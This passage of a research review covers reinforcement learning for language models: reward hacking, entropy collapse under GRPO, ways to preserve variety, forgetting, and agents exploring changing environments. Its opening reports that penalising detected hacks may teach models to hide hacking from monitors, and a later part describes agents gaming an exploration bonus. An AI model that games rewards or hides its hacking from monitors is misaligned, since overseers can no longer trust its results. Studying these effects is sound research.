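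A better verifier reduces reward hacking but does not eliminate it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a panel of stronger models checked the improvements that a strong verifier had credited during training. The panel rejected 15 to 21 per cent of them in medicine and 19 to 28 per cent in science, but these shares did not grow over time.

All these repairs depend on someone noticing the hack. Penalising the model whenever a monitor detects a hack may teach it to hide its hacking, according to a 2025 result by Baker and colleagues that Deng and colleagues cite. The model would then explore ways around the monitor as well as the verifier.

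### Penalties for leaving a reference policy

Designers often try to limit hacking by penalising the model for departing from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The model maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far its probabilities have moved from those of the reference, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. For a single response, the best policy is

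$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the reference model hacks once in 10,000 responses, and a hack earns a reward of 1 while every other response earns 0. With $\beta = 0.2$, the trained model hacks 1.5 per cent of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$ it hacks 69 per cent of the time, and with $\beta = 0.05$ it almost always hacks. The protection disappears over quite a narrow range of $\beta$.

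The penalty helps more when honest success is possible. If honest solutions earn the same reward as the hack and the reference model produces them 100 times as often as the hack, the best policy also produces them 100 times as often, whatever the value of $\beta$. If the reference model almost never solves the problem honestly, the penalty doesn't favour honest solutions over the hack in this way. Weakening the penalty so that the model can learn rare but genuine solutions makes equally rare hacks just as easy to learn.

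A reference model contaminated with hacking examples weakens the protection further. Always giving a response that the reference model gives with probability $p$ incurs a penalty of $\beta \ln(1/p)$, which is $9.2\beta$ for a response given once in 10,000 times but only $4.6\beta$ for one given once in 100. Lyu and colleagues note that in *Countdown-Code*, hacking examples making up about 1 per cent of the fine-tuning data were enough for the behaviour to resurface in reinforcement learning. They trained their own models without a penalty, so their results do not show how much a penalty would have delayed the hacking.

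In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained language models on an imperfect reward and scored them with a more reliable one. Penalising a model for moving away from the reference model did not measurably improve the reliable score it reached at a given distance from that reference, so the penalty acted much like stopping training early.

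## Loss of variety when language models are trained by reinforcement

Even when the reward is correct, reinforcement learning can make a language model's answers less varied. The model solves more problems on the first attempt, but it may lose solutions it used to find occasionally.

Most of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer, for example against the known solution to a mathematics problem. The model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token is an action, and the state is the problem plus everything the model has written so far.

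A widely used algorithm is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. For each problem, the model samples a group of $K$ answers, often eight, and the verifier gives each one a reward $r_i$ of 1 or 0. The algorithm then calculates each answer's advantage, which compares it with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_K)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_K)}$$

If two of the eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The update makes the tokens in the right answers more probable and those in the wrong answers less probable, in proportion to these advantages. If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Basic GRPO has no bonus for uncertainty or novelty.

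### How pass@1 can rise while pass@k falls

Pass@1 is the average share of problems a model solves in a single attempt. Pass@k is the share it solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^k$.

Suppose a test has two problems. Before training, the model solves the first in 30 per cent of attempts and the second in 2 per cent. After training, it solves the first in 90 per cent of attempts and never solves the second.

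| Attempts per problem | Score before training | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 4 | 42% | 50% |
| 64 | 86% | 50% |

The trained model is better than the original if the user will take its first answer, but worse if the user can check 64 answers and keep one that works.

GRPO can produce this result because it seldom samples the rare solution. At a success rate of 2 per cent, a group of eight answers contains no right one 85 per cent of the time. Meanwhile, updates on easier problems change the same network, and the rare solution may disappear before training has rewarded it often enough. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, proposed this explanation and tested it on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. On olympiad-level mathematics, GRPO raised pass@1 from 10.2 to 25.1 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 69.1 to 68.3 per cent.

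On a separate set of 3,000 problems, Zhou found that the losses were concentrated among those the original model solved in fewer than one attempt in ten but had a fair chance of solving within 256 attempts. Pass@256 on these problems fell by 39 points, but the size of this drop is doubtful because Zhou counts 654 lost problems in this group and only 201 in the whole set.

### Why the update reduces entropy

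Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. When nothing was done to prevent it, policy entropy always dropped sharply at the start and kept falling towards zero, a pattern called entropy collapse. On average, 73 per cent of the fall in entropy and 76 per cent of the gain in performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps.

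Suppose a model solves a problem correctly by algebra with probability 0.6 and correctly by geometry with probability 0.1, and otherwise gives a wrong solution. The average reward is 0.7, so both correct solutions have an advantage (reward minus average reward, here not divided by the standard deviation) of 0.3, and the wrong one has an advantage of −0.7. Each solution's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score, and a basic policy-gradient update changes that score by the learning rate times the solution's probability times its advantage. With a learning rate of 1, the score for algebra rises by 0.18, but the score for geometry rises by only 0.03. The new probabilities are 0.675 for algebra, 0.097 for geometry and 0.228 for the wrong solution, and policy entropy falls from 0.90 to 0.83. Geometry becomes less likely even though it is correct, because the model samples algebra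 more often and therefore reinforces it more.

In general, for a small learning rate $\eta$, the change in entropy in state $s$ is approximately

$$\Delta H(s) \approx -\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\log \pi(a\mid s),\; \pi(a\mid s)\,A(s,a)\big)$$

Entropy falls when the actions the model already favours tend to have high advantages, as they usually do for a competent model. Reinforcing a rare but successful action raises entropy. Cui and colleagues measured the covariance between action probability and advantage during training and found that it stayed positive, which explains the steady decline in entropy.

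### A ceiling on performance

The same runs followed a simple relation between the score $R$ on test problems and the policy entropy $H$:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the training data. The score reaches its maximum, $b - a$, when the entropy falls to zero. For example, with $a = 10$ and $b = 60$, the score is 33 at an entropy of 1, 44 at 0.5, 49 at 0.1 and 50 at zero. A model with almost no entropy left therefore has little to gain from further training of the same kind.

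Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 36 training steps of Qwen2.5 models and used it to predict the next 200, with a typical error of about one percentage point. Results from three reinforcement learning algorithms followed the same curve.

The curve describes training without entropy control, so the ceiling it predicts is not a fixed limit of the model. Cui and colleagues exceeded the usual performance by changing the update, and they note that researchers using other models or data sources have seen different patterns. A good fit doesn't prove that low entropy causes the plateau, because a model that has learned all it can from its training problems would also have low entropy.

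### New abilities or better use of old ones

If training only makes existing solutions more likely, the original model should be able to match the trained one given enough attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better when the number of attempts per problem, $k$, was small, but the original models overtook them as $k$ rose into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter model scored about 9 points higher at $k = 128$ before reinforcement learning than after it.

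Lucky guesses could inflate these scores, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in one dataset. The original model had answered 25 of these problems correctly, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained valid reasoning. On a set of competition problems, the original model could also solve nearly every problem that the trained model could. They concluded that current reinforcement training does not produce fundamentally new reasoning. By contrast, a model trained to copy a stronger model's solutions outperformed its original version at every $k$.

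Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, replied that a falling total can hide real gains. They tracked problems that a model had failed in all 256 attempts before training. Some became solvable, mostly early in training, but a larger number of other problems became unsolvable. When they restricted updates to problems on which every sampled answer was wrong, pass@256 rose above the original model's level on difficult benchmarks. (They used a version of the algorithm that still lowers the probability of wrong answers when the whole group is wrong.)

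The disagreement depends partly on what counts as new. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 77 per cent chance of failing 256 times in a row. A problem that becomes solvable after training may therefore be one the model could already solve, but very rarely. Making such a solution common is as useful as discovering it for someone who can make only a few attempts, but it is a different kind of learning.

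The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the model's earlier training. According to *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning applied directly to a partly pretrained model raised both pass@1 and pass@32. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy example solutions, reinforcement learning mostly raised pass@1. The paper suggests that the fine-tuned model had already seen solutions to the same problems and so had less to discover.

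Results from late 2026 still show sharpening in the standard setting. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-14B raised pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered pass@64 from 66.7 to 63.3 per cent. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed models' final choice of output but not how they represented arithmetic errors internally.

The experiments support the view that common recipes usually cause sharpening, but not that reinforcement learning in general is limited to it. They mostly use open models with up to 32 billion parameters, trained on mathematics. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training could take a model past its original limits. Yuan and colleagues found that longer training lowered pass@256, but their model was repeating the same roughly 7,500 problems, so we can't infer from this what a long run on much more varied problems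 would do.

### Ways to preserve variety

An entropy bonus, the obvious remedy, is difficult to tune for language models. In experiments by Cui and colleagues, weights of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect, while 0.01 made entropy explode. A weight of 0.005 kept entropy stable but did not outperform other methods.

A language model chooses from a large vocabulary, and most tokens make no sense at any given point. If an entropy bonus gives nonsensical tokens a combined probability of 1 in 1,000 at each step, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) reports that a simple entropy bonus often led to incoherent text. It also reports that other methods kept entropy at a moderate level but performed much worse than its own method, which makes entropy on a small set of target problems change in the same way as entropy on general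 data.

Other methods therefore encourage randomness selectively. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) finds high entropy at tokens that connect steps of reasoning, such as "because" and "however", and adds a limited entropy term to the advantage. *Asymmetric Advantage Modulation Calibrates Entropy Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) preserves entropy in successful answers and reduces it in failed ones.

Looser clipping lets the probabilities of rare tokens rise further. Like PPO, GRPO normally stops reinforcing a token once its probability has risen by 20 per cent since the model sampled the answers. A token with a probability of 1 per cent can therefore reach only about 1.2 per cent in one round of updates, while a token at 90 per cent can reach 100. A common adjustment raises the upper limit to 28 per cent. Cui and colleagues found that this increased entropy and improved performance early on, but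 training later became unstable. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) reports better results on several benchmarks from varying the clipping limits during training, for example to raise entropy first and lower it later.

Cui and colleagues proposed two methods that act directly on the covariance. A tiny share of tokens has a covariance hundreds of times the average and causes most of the collapse. Clip-Cov leaves some of these tokens out of the update, and KL-Cov penalises large changes in the probabilities of such tokens. Each method affects at most about one token in 500. The table gives average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks.

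| Training method | 7-billion-parameter model | 32-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| GRPO with looser clipping | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

Cui and colleagues found no consistent relation between the level at which they held entropy and the model's performance, so these gains do not mean that more entropy is always better.

A designer can also train for pass@k instead of pass@1. The value of raising a problem's success rate $p$ is then

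$$\frac{d}{dp}\left[1-(1-p)^k\right] = k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

When a model makes $k = 16$ attempts at a problem, raising its chance of success per attempt from 2 to 3 per cent increases the chance of at least one success by 11 percentage points, while raising it from 50 to 51 per cent adds almost nothing. Training for pass@k therefore concentrates on problems the model rarely solves.

Yuan and colleagues used this principle to weight the updates, and also reduced the weight given to right answers. On the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, the resulting model's pass@256 was 63.3 per cent, compared with 53.3 per cent for the original model and 46.7 per cent after GRPO. The competition has only 30 problems, so the gain over the original model is three problems. On three larger benchmarks, pass@256 matched the original model's or exceeded it by less than half a percentage point. First-attempt accuracy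 was somewhat lower than with GRPO. On one of these benchmarks, pass@1 was 37.1 per cent, compared with 39.6 per cent for GRPO.

Zhou applies GRPO only to problems that the original model solves at least once in eight attempts. On the rest, the method penalises the model for moving away from its original answers. Over three training runs, this raised average pass@1 to 29.0 per cent and pass@256 to 73.0 per cent, both higher than with GRPO alone. In one run with a single setting, a uniform entropy bonus raised pass@256 from 68.4 to 70.8 per cent but lowered pass@1 from 25.0 to 22.9 per cent.

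A uniform penalty for moving away from the original model has had inconsistent effects. It raised pass@256 by about two points in Zhou's single run, but Yue and colleagues found that adding a penalty weaker than Zhou's left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower.

Stopping training earlier is a simpler way to preserve variety. When Yuan and colleagues extended ordinary training from 5 to 20 passes through the data, average pass@1 on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent.

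Novelty bonuses reward answers that differ from the model's other answers. Two answers can use different words for the same idea, so *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) trains a classifier to judge whether answers differ in meaning, then rewards both that difference and quality. The paper reports better and more varied answers in creative writing, instruction following and competition mathematics. It attributes the better quality to increased exploration during training.

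### Variety and performance on unfamiliar tasks

Most of these gains come from models trained and tested on mathematics. Even the test Yue and colleagues describe as outside the training domain uses other mathematics problems. A model that solves more competition problems because it kept several methods in use may still fail when the rules or the type of task change.

*Stage-1 Controls the Entropy Regime, Not the Outcome* (Shen, 2026) comes closer to testing this. Shen prepared three versions of a vision-language model, then trained each on geometry problems with GRPO. Two versions had first learned by copying a larger model's correct solutions. The third had written its own solutions while learning to match the larger model's probability for each token, and it began reinforcement learning with several times the policy entropy of the others.

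Before reinforcement learning, the high-entropy version had a pass@16 of 74.4 per cent on geometry, compared with 72.4 and 69.2 per cent for the other two. Afterwards, all three scored between 72.4 and 73.5 per cent, although the high-entropy version still had higher entropy than the others. On MathVista, a broader test of mathematics with images, all three scored between 88.5 and 89.7 per cent before and after reinforcement learning. Shen found no evidence that the extra entropy helped with the different tasks.

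The study is small and did not repeat its training runs. The high-entropy version learned from all 2,101 training problems, while the other two saw only the 807 that the larger model had solved, so entropy was not the only difference. The study can't rule out a modest benefit, and MathVista still tests mathematics.

*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that entropy declined faster on prompts from the training domain than on prompts from outside it. A model that gives nearly identical answers to training problems may therefore still vary its answers to other problems. The paper also links severe entropy collapse to poor calibration, meaning that the model's confidence no longer matches how often it is right.

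There is little direct evidence on whether high entropy makes language models more robust. A better test would be to train the same model on the same data at several entropy levels, with repeated runs, and then change the rules of the task. The comparison should be between models with equal scores on the original task, so that a generally better model isn't mistaken for a more robust one. The experiments by Cui and colleagues, by Zhou, and by Yuan and colleagues were not designed to do this.

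### Comparisons with supervised fine-tuning

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning by training models with each method on tasks that included visual navigation, then changing the rules or the images. Models trained by reinforcement performed better under both kinds of change, while the fine-tuned models tended to follow the rules they had memorised. The models trained by reinforcement still needed some supervised fine-tuning first so that they gave their answers in a stable format.

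Exploration may not have caused reinforcement learning's advantage over fine-tuning, because the two methods learn from different answers and only reinforcement learning penalises the model's own mistakes. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) attributes much of the difference to the training data and proposes filtering the fine-tuning examples to narrow it. The length of training also matters. In Shen's study, fine-tuning for 100 steps raised the score on MathVista by 2.1 points, while continuing to 200 steps with the same recipe left it 9.5 points below the original model. Testing only the longer run would have made fine-tuning look much more harmful than it needs to be.

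### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills during new training, under reinforcement learning (GRPO) and supervised fine-tuning. They taught a 3-billion-parameter language model mathematics, science questions or tool use, and taught a robot model to pick up a can. They trained dozens of models with different settings to compare the two methods at equal performance on the new task. Scores on older tasks hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell substantially with fine-tuning. In mathematics, even a small gain from fine-tuning came with a sharp loss on the older tasks.

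Forgetting depended on how far the model had moved from its original behaviour on the new task, measured by

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\right]$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model, $\pi$ is the trained one and $x$ is a prompt from the new task. In the language-model experiments, this distance accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in forgetting. Reinforcement learning tends to keep the distance small because it reinforces answers the model already gives. Supervised fine-tuning can pull the model towards answers it would hardly ever have written.

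To check this explanation, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network to say whether a handwritten digit was odd or even. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an image of an even digit, so many solutions were equally accurate. They calculated the solution closest to the original network and trained a network on it with supervised fine-tuning. This network forgot less than the one trained by reinforcement, although it did no exploring of its own. Fine-tuning a network on answers from a model trained by reinforcement gave the same balance of learning and forgetting as reinforcement learning.

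These results suggest that reinforcement learning protects old skills by keeping the model close to its original behaviour, rather than by exploring widely, and that low policy entropy and forgetting are separate problems. Shenfeld and colleagues used GRPO without a penalty for leaving the original model. Cui and colleagues saw entropy collapse in similar training, yet Shenfeld and colleagues found that the old skills survived. They tested those skills on standard benchmarks but did not test the model on altered versions of the new task, so their results do not show whether the new skill would survive a change in conditions.

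## Language-model agents in environments that change

Reinforcement learning can leave a language model's old skills intact, but an agent also needs those skills to keep working when its environment changes. A deployed agent usually has fixed weights, so it cannot adapt through further training. It can still explore within its context, the text the model reads before each action, which contains the instructions and a record of what the agent has done and seen. If $h_t$ is that record at step $t$, the agent draws its action from $\pi(a \mid h_t)$. A new entry in $h_t$ can change the action probabilities even though the weights that define $\pi$ stay the same.

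If a language model planned the courier's route each morning from a log of her past trips, a single trip south after the bypass opened could change its choice the next morning without any training, but the model would first have to send her south.

*Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024) gave language models bandit problems, with the description of the arms and the history of rewards in the prompt. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) sums up early findings that most models exploited known rewards greedily, although some prompts got better results from GPT-4. It also reports that models trained on bandits could handle runs six times longer than those in training. Training with reinforcement learning generalised to other kinds of bandit more reliably than supervised fine-tuning did.

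### Hidden rules that change without notice

The strongest agents of 2026 explore a great deal. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight models could work out a hidden rule and then notice that it had changed. In one task, the agent supervises a factory's schedule and chooses one of four responses to each work order, from leaving the schedule alone to moving the order to another production line. It sees eight measurements for each order, such as the labour hours remaining, but only three matter. The hidden rule combines those three into a score for how strong the response should be. The rule may add them up, require all or any of them to pass a threshold, or check them in order of priority.

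An episode has 12 batches of eight orders. Before each batch, the agent may invent up to 16 orders, called probes, and see what each response to them would earn. After the fifth, sixth or seventh batch, the rule changes without announcement. A new measurement replaces one of the three, and the effect of another reverses. The agent still sees its scores, but the software removes completed orders and the agent's responses to them from the context. The agent can therefore tell from a fall in its scores that something has changed, but it has to probe to find out what.

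The main measure is calibrated accuracy,

$$\text{CA} = \frac{\bar p - \bar b}{1 - \bar b}$$

where $\bar p$ is the agent's average credit per order, from 0 for the worst response to 1 for the best, and $\bar b$ is the average credit for responding at random. Random choice thus scores 0 and perfect choice scores 100 per cent. If random choice earns 0.4 and the agent earns 0.8, its calibrated accuracy is 67 per cent. The last column of the table scores how well the agent's descriptions of the rule, before and after the change, captured what had changed.

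| Model | Calibrated accuracy | Probes per episode | Recognition of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67% | 88 | 64% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 62% | 99 | 48% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 53% | 113 | 45% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38% | 42 | 26% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35% | 23 | 10% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 21% | 13 | 10% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12% | 8 | 14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% | 5 | 6% |

The two weakest models did little better than chance even before the change. The other six lost an average of 26.9 points in the first batch after the change and recovered only partly. In the last two batches, they were still 6.9 to 19.2 points below their own earlier level.

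The changing rule accounts for only part of the difficulty. When Wang and colleagues kept the rule fixed, average accuracy rose by 5.3 points across the seven models they retested (all but Gemini). DeepSeek gained 14.7 points, but GPT-6 Sol gained less than one. GPT-6 Sol used 57 probes per episode under the fixed rule and 99 under the changing one, which suggests that it responded to the change by exploring more.

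### More probes or better evidence

To test whether agents fail because they explore too little, Wang and colleagues required a minimum number of probes before every batch. In six of the models, the average number of probes rose from 33.9 to 53.8 per episode, but average accuracy changed by less than half a point. The seventh, GPT-6 Sol, went from 99 probes to 120, and its accuracy fell by 7.9 points. Average accuracy across all seven models fell by 1.4 points, which was not statistically significant.

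In the table, models that chose to probe more tended to be more accurate. The results from forced probes suggest that this is mainly because capable models both probe more and make better use of what they find.

Supplying evidence by having the software leave completed orders in the context worked much better. Average accuracy rose by 10.3 points, and six of the seven models improved. GPT-6 Luna gained 16.4 points while making about as many probes as before. These gains came even though a completed order shows the result of only one response and a probe shows the results of all four. Wang and colleagues infer that agents are bad at choosing informative probes, though they did not measure how informative the probes were. The amount of evidence may also have mattered, because by the last batch the context held 88 completed orders, more than most of the models had probed even when forced to.

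Old evidence can also mislead an agent. Qwen3.8-27B was the only model that did worse when it could see the completed orders. It cut its probes from 42 to 17 per episode and almost never repeated an old probe after the change. Repeating a probe is a direct test, because a different result for the same order means that the rule has changed. Within most of the stronger models, the agent described the change more accurately in episodes where it repeated more probes.

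A well-chosen probe doesn't help if the agent misreads the result. In one factory episode, a rising production rate called for a weaker response at first and a stronger one after the environment changed. GPT-6 Sol tested two orders that differed only in production rate, and the results showed that stronger responses had become more favourable for the order with the higher rate. The agent correctly identified the measurement that had replaced one of the original three, but it still believed that a rising rate called for a weaker response. It therefore chose the strongest response for an order with a sharply falling rate and received the lowest possible score.

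This mistake was typical. Across all eight models, agents identified 33.5 per cent of the replacements but only 10.8 per cent of the reversals. In 36 per cent of episodes, the agent's final description of the important measurements and their effects was identical to the one it gave before the change.

### When a successful method stops working

A change can also break an assumption that an agent has always made. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, using terminal agents, which carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. Their system, AGNI, starts with a task that GPT-5.5 has solved. It lists the assumptions behind the successful solutions, such as that a folder is writable or a program is installed, and changes the computer so that one of them is false. The instructions and the test for success stay the same. AGNI keeps the altered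 task only if the original reference solution now fails, an adapted one works, and GPT-5.5 succeeds at least once in eight fresh attempts.

The adaptation gap is the success rate on the original tasks minus the success rate on the altered ones:

$$\Delta_{\text{adapt}} = P_{\text{base}} - P_{\text{novel}}$$

On a set of 140 pairs of tasks, the average success rate of seven models fell from 84.1 to 53.4 per cent. On two other sets, it fell from 63.6 to 37.6 per cent and from 56.2 to 39.8 per cent.

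Models that did well on the original tasks did not always adapt well. In the first set, GPT-5.4-mini solved 94.5 per cent of the original tasks and 61.9 per cent of the altered ones, while Kimi-2.6 solved 92.7 and 74.7 per cent. The gap between the two scores can make weak models look more robust than they are. On the hardest set, Mistral-Large-3's gap was only 14 points, half that of GPT-5.4-mini, but it lost two-thirds of its successes, while GPT-5.4-mini lost about two-fifths.

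More reasoning before each action often helped. Raising GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high increased its success on altered tasks from 41.5 to 61.9 per cent. Kimi-2.6 did best at medium effort and slightly worse at high.

### Noticing a change and acting on it

When Singh and colleagues used the instructions to tell the models what had changed, without suggesting what to do about it, the models recovered an average of 71.7 per cent of the gap. The description both alerted the models to the change and spared them the work of finding the cause, so the recovery does not establish that they had failed because they did not notice the change. Records of the agents' steps suggest that many of them failed to find the cause.

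GPT-5.5 recognised that something was wrong in 80.6 per cent of its runs on altered tasks, and Grok-4.20 did so in 80.0 per cent. GPT-5.5 went on to identify the cause in 78.5 per cent of runs and to find a method that got past the obstacle in 77.5 per cent. Grok-4.20 managed this in only 55.3 and 47.1 per cent. It repeated a failed approach at least once in 41 per cent of runs, compared with 10 per cent for GPT-5.5. (GPT-5.5 also labelled these steps, so the comparison depends on its judgement.)

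In one task, the agent had to start a server in the background, but AGNI had blocked nohup, the command most agents use for this. In one run, GPT-5.4-mini read the error log, saw that nohup was the problem, and started the server without it. In another run, the same model kept trying variants of the blocked command and never got the server working.

Some changes produce no error, so an agent can discover them only by checking results that look fine. Another task was to count the lines containing words such as "ERROR" in a set of logs. AGNI had saved the logs in a different text encoding, so an ordinary search found no matches. In one run, GPT-5.5, the strongest model overall, reported the zeros as its answer. GPT-5.4-mini checked them by inspecting the raw bytes and found the right counts.

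### Training in altered environments

Singh and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with GRPO on three different sets of 8,000 terminal tasks to see what would improve adaptation. The first set contained only ordinary tasks. The other two each contained 4,000 ordinary tasks and 4,000 altered ones. In one of these, the altered tasks were unrelated to the ordinary ones, and in the other, they were altered forms of the same 4,000 tasks. The table shows success rates on the 140 pairs, none of which appeared in training. The last column is the second success rate divided by the first.

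| Training | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Gap | Share of success kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% | 29.2 | 20% |
| Ordinary tasks | 56.9% | 11.1% | 45.8 | 20% |
| Half altered, unrelated tasks | 56.2% | 27.6% | 28.6 | 49% |
| Half altered, same tasks in both forms | 59.8% | 29.5% | 30.4 | 49% |
| Same tasks in both forms, with labelled steps | 64.3% | 37.9% | 26.4 | 59% |
| Same, with a bonus for exploratory fixes | 53.9% | 25.1% | 28.8 | 47% |

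Ordinary reinforcement learning widened the gap between the model's success rates on original and altered tasks from 29.2 to 45.8 points, because success on the original tasks rose. The success rate on altered tasks was about a fifth of the rate on original tasks both before and after training, so training did not make the model proportionally more fragile.

Training on altered tasks more than doubled success on new altered tasks and hardly changed success on the original ones. As with domain randomisation, the designers supplied variation that the agent could not have found by exploring the unaltered computers. The benefit carried over only weakly to a harder set of tasks, where success on altered versions rose from 2.7 per cent to 4.1 or 5.0 per cent.

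The ratio can also improve without training on altered tasks. A method called ECHO, which also trains the model to predict what the terminal will print, used only ordinary tasks. It raised success to 68.7 per cent on original tasks and 26.3 per cent on altered ones, a ratio of 38 per cent. Learning what a command should print may help the model recognise an unexpected result, though the experiment did not test this explanation.

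For the labelled steps, the model had to state before running each command whether its purpose was to execute, inspect, diagnose, revise or verify. Adding this instruction to an already trained model raised success on altered tasks from 29.5 to 32.6 per cent. Training the model with the instruction from the start raised success to 37.9 per cent.

Singh and colleagues also tried rewarding the exploratory steps themselves. If the agent followed a failed command with a step it labelled as diagnosis or revision, it earned a small bonus for each new fix it then tried, up to two. They added small penalties for failed and repeated commands to discourage the agent from failing on purpose. With these rewards and penalties, the agent labelled a step as diagnosis or revision soon after a failure in 88.2 per cent of runs, up from 31.5 per cent. But failed commands rose from 17 to 41 per cent of all commands,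 and success on altered tasks fell from 37.9 to 25.1 per cent.

The software could check the label and whether the command was new, but not whether the diagnosis was right, so the bonus was a flawed proxy. The loss disappeared when the designers added further credit for checking the result and declaring the task finished, given only if the task succeeded. The success rate on altered tasks was then 38.8 per cent, barely higher than with no bonus for exploring.

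### Rewarding coverage

In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) got much better results with a different exploration reward, based on coverage. For each simulated environment, they listed the places, objects and interactions that an agent could discover. The reward was the share of this list that the agent found while exploring without a task.

Without a reward for coverage, training made agents explore less. Across three environments, Qwen3-4B found an average of 28.5 per cent of the items before training and 18.8 per cent after GRPO on tasks alone. In one simulated bedroom, an agent trained only on tasks looked around once and declared that it had finished. An agent also trained for coverage took 49 steps and found 87 per cent of the items.

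Ye and colleagues trained agents with five runs on tasks for every run of free exploration. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, Qwen3-4B completed 90.5 per cent of tasks after this training, compared with 84.6 per cent after training on tasks alone. When the agents could first explore and write notes, the agent trained to explore improved to 92.7 per cent, while the other did not improve, completing 84.3 per cent.

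They then altered ALFWorld by moving objects, changing what an agent must do before using them (such as opening a container that used to be open), and adding similar objects as distractors. The agent trained only on tasks did much worse in the altered homes. The agent trained for coverage did not have as large a drop in performance, and when it could explore first, it had the highest success rate and the smallest drop of the agents compared.

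The amount and quality of exploration mattered here too. With five exploration runs for every task run, success without prior exploration fell to 79.5 per cent. Notes from only ten steps of exploration made a separate agent worse at its tasks. Notes from most of the open models also slightly reduced that agent's success. Claude Opus 4.5 had found 89.5 per cent of the items, and its notes raised the agent's success by 8.6 points.

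The method needs a list of things to discover, which it takes from the simulator's records, and designers rarely have such a list for a real environment. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that many real environments are also too large to explore before starting a task. *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents* (2026) questions what a success rate in ALFWorld can show.

### Learning to explore across several attempts

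Designers can avoid listing discoveries in advance by rewarding exploration only when it leads to later success. Meta-reinforcement learning does this by training an agent on many tasks so that it learns how to learn a new one. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, gave Qwen3-4B up to three attempts at each task. After a failed attempt, the agent wrote a reflection on what had gone wrong and read it before trying again. Training maximised

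$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} \gamma^n R_n\right]$$

where $R_n$ is the reward from attempt $n$, $N$ is the number of attempts, and $\gamma$, normally 0.6, makes later success count for less.

Suppose an agent has two attempts at a task, and success is worth 1 on the first attempt and 0.6 on the second. If the agent acts on its best guess, it succeeds 40 per cent of the time at first and, if it fails, 10 per cent of the time on the retry, for an expected value of $0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.6 \times 0.1 \approx 0.44$. If it uses the first attempt to explore, it always fails that attempt but succeeds 90 per cent of the time on the second, for an expected value of $0.6 \times 0.9 = 0.54$. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which counts each attempt separately, would favour the guess.

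In Minesweeper, the agent trained across attempts won 44.1 per cent of games on its first attempt, compared with 52.0 per cent for the best agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. Within three attempts, the agent trained across attempts won 74.4 per cent of games and the other agent won 55.1 per cent. Results on a shopping task followed the same pattern.

The agents also did better than those trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on two kinds of ALFWorld chore that were absent from training. Success rose from 58.1 to 81.0 per cent on chores that involve cooling an object, and from 36.0 to 50.2 per cent on those that involve moving two objects. Training took about twice as long because the attempts had to run one after another.

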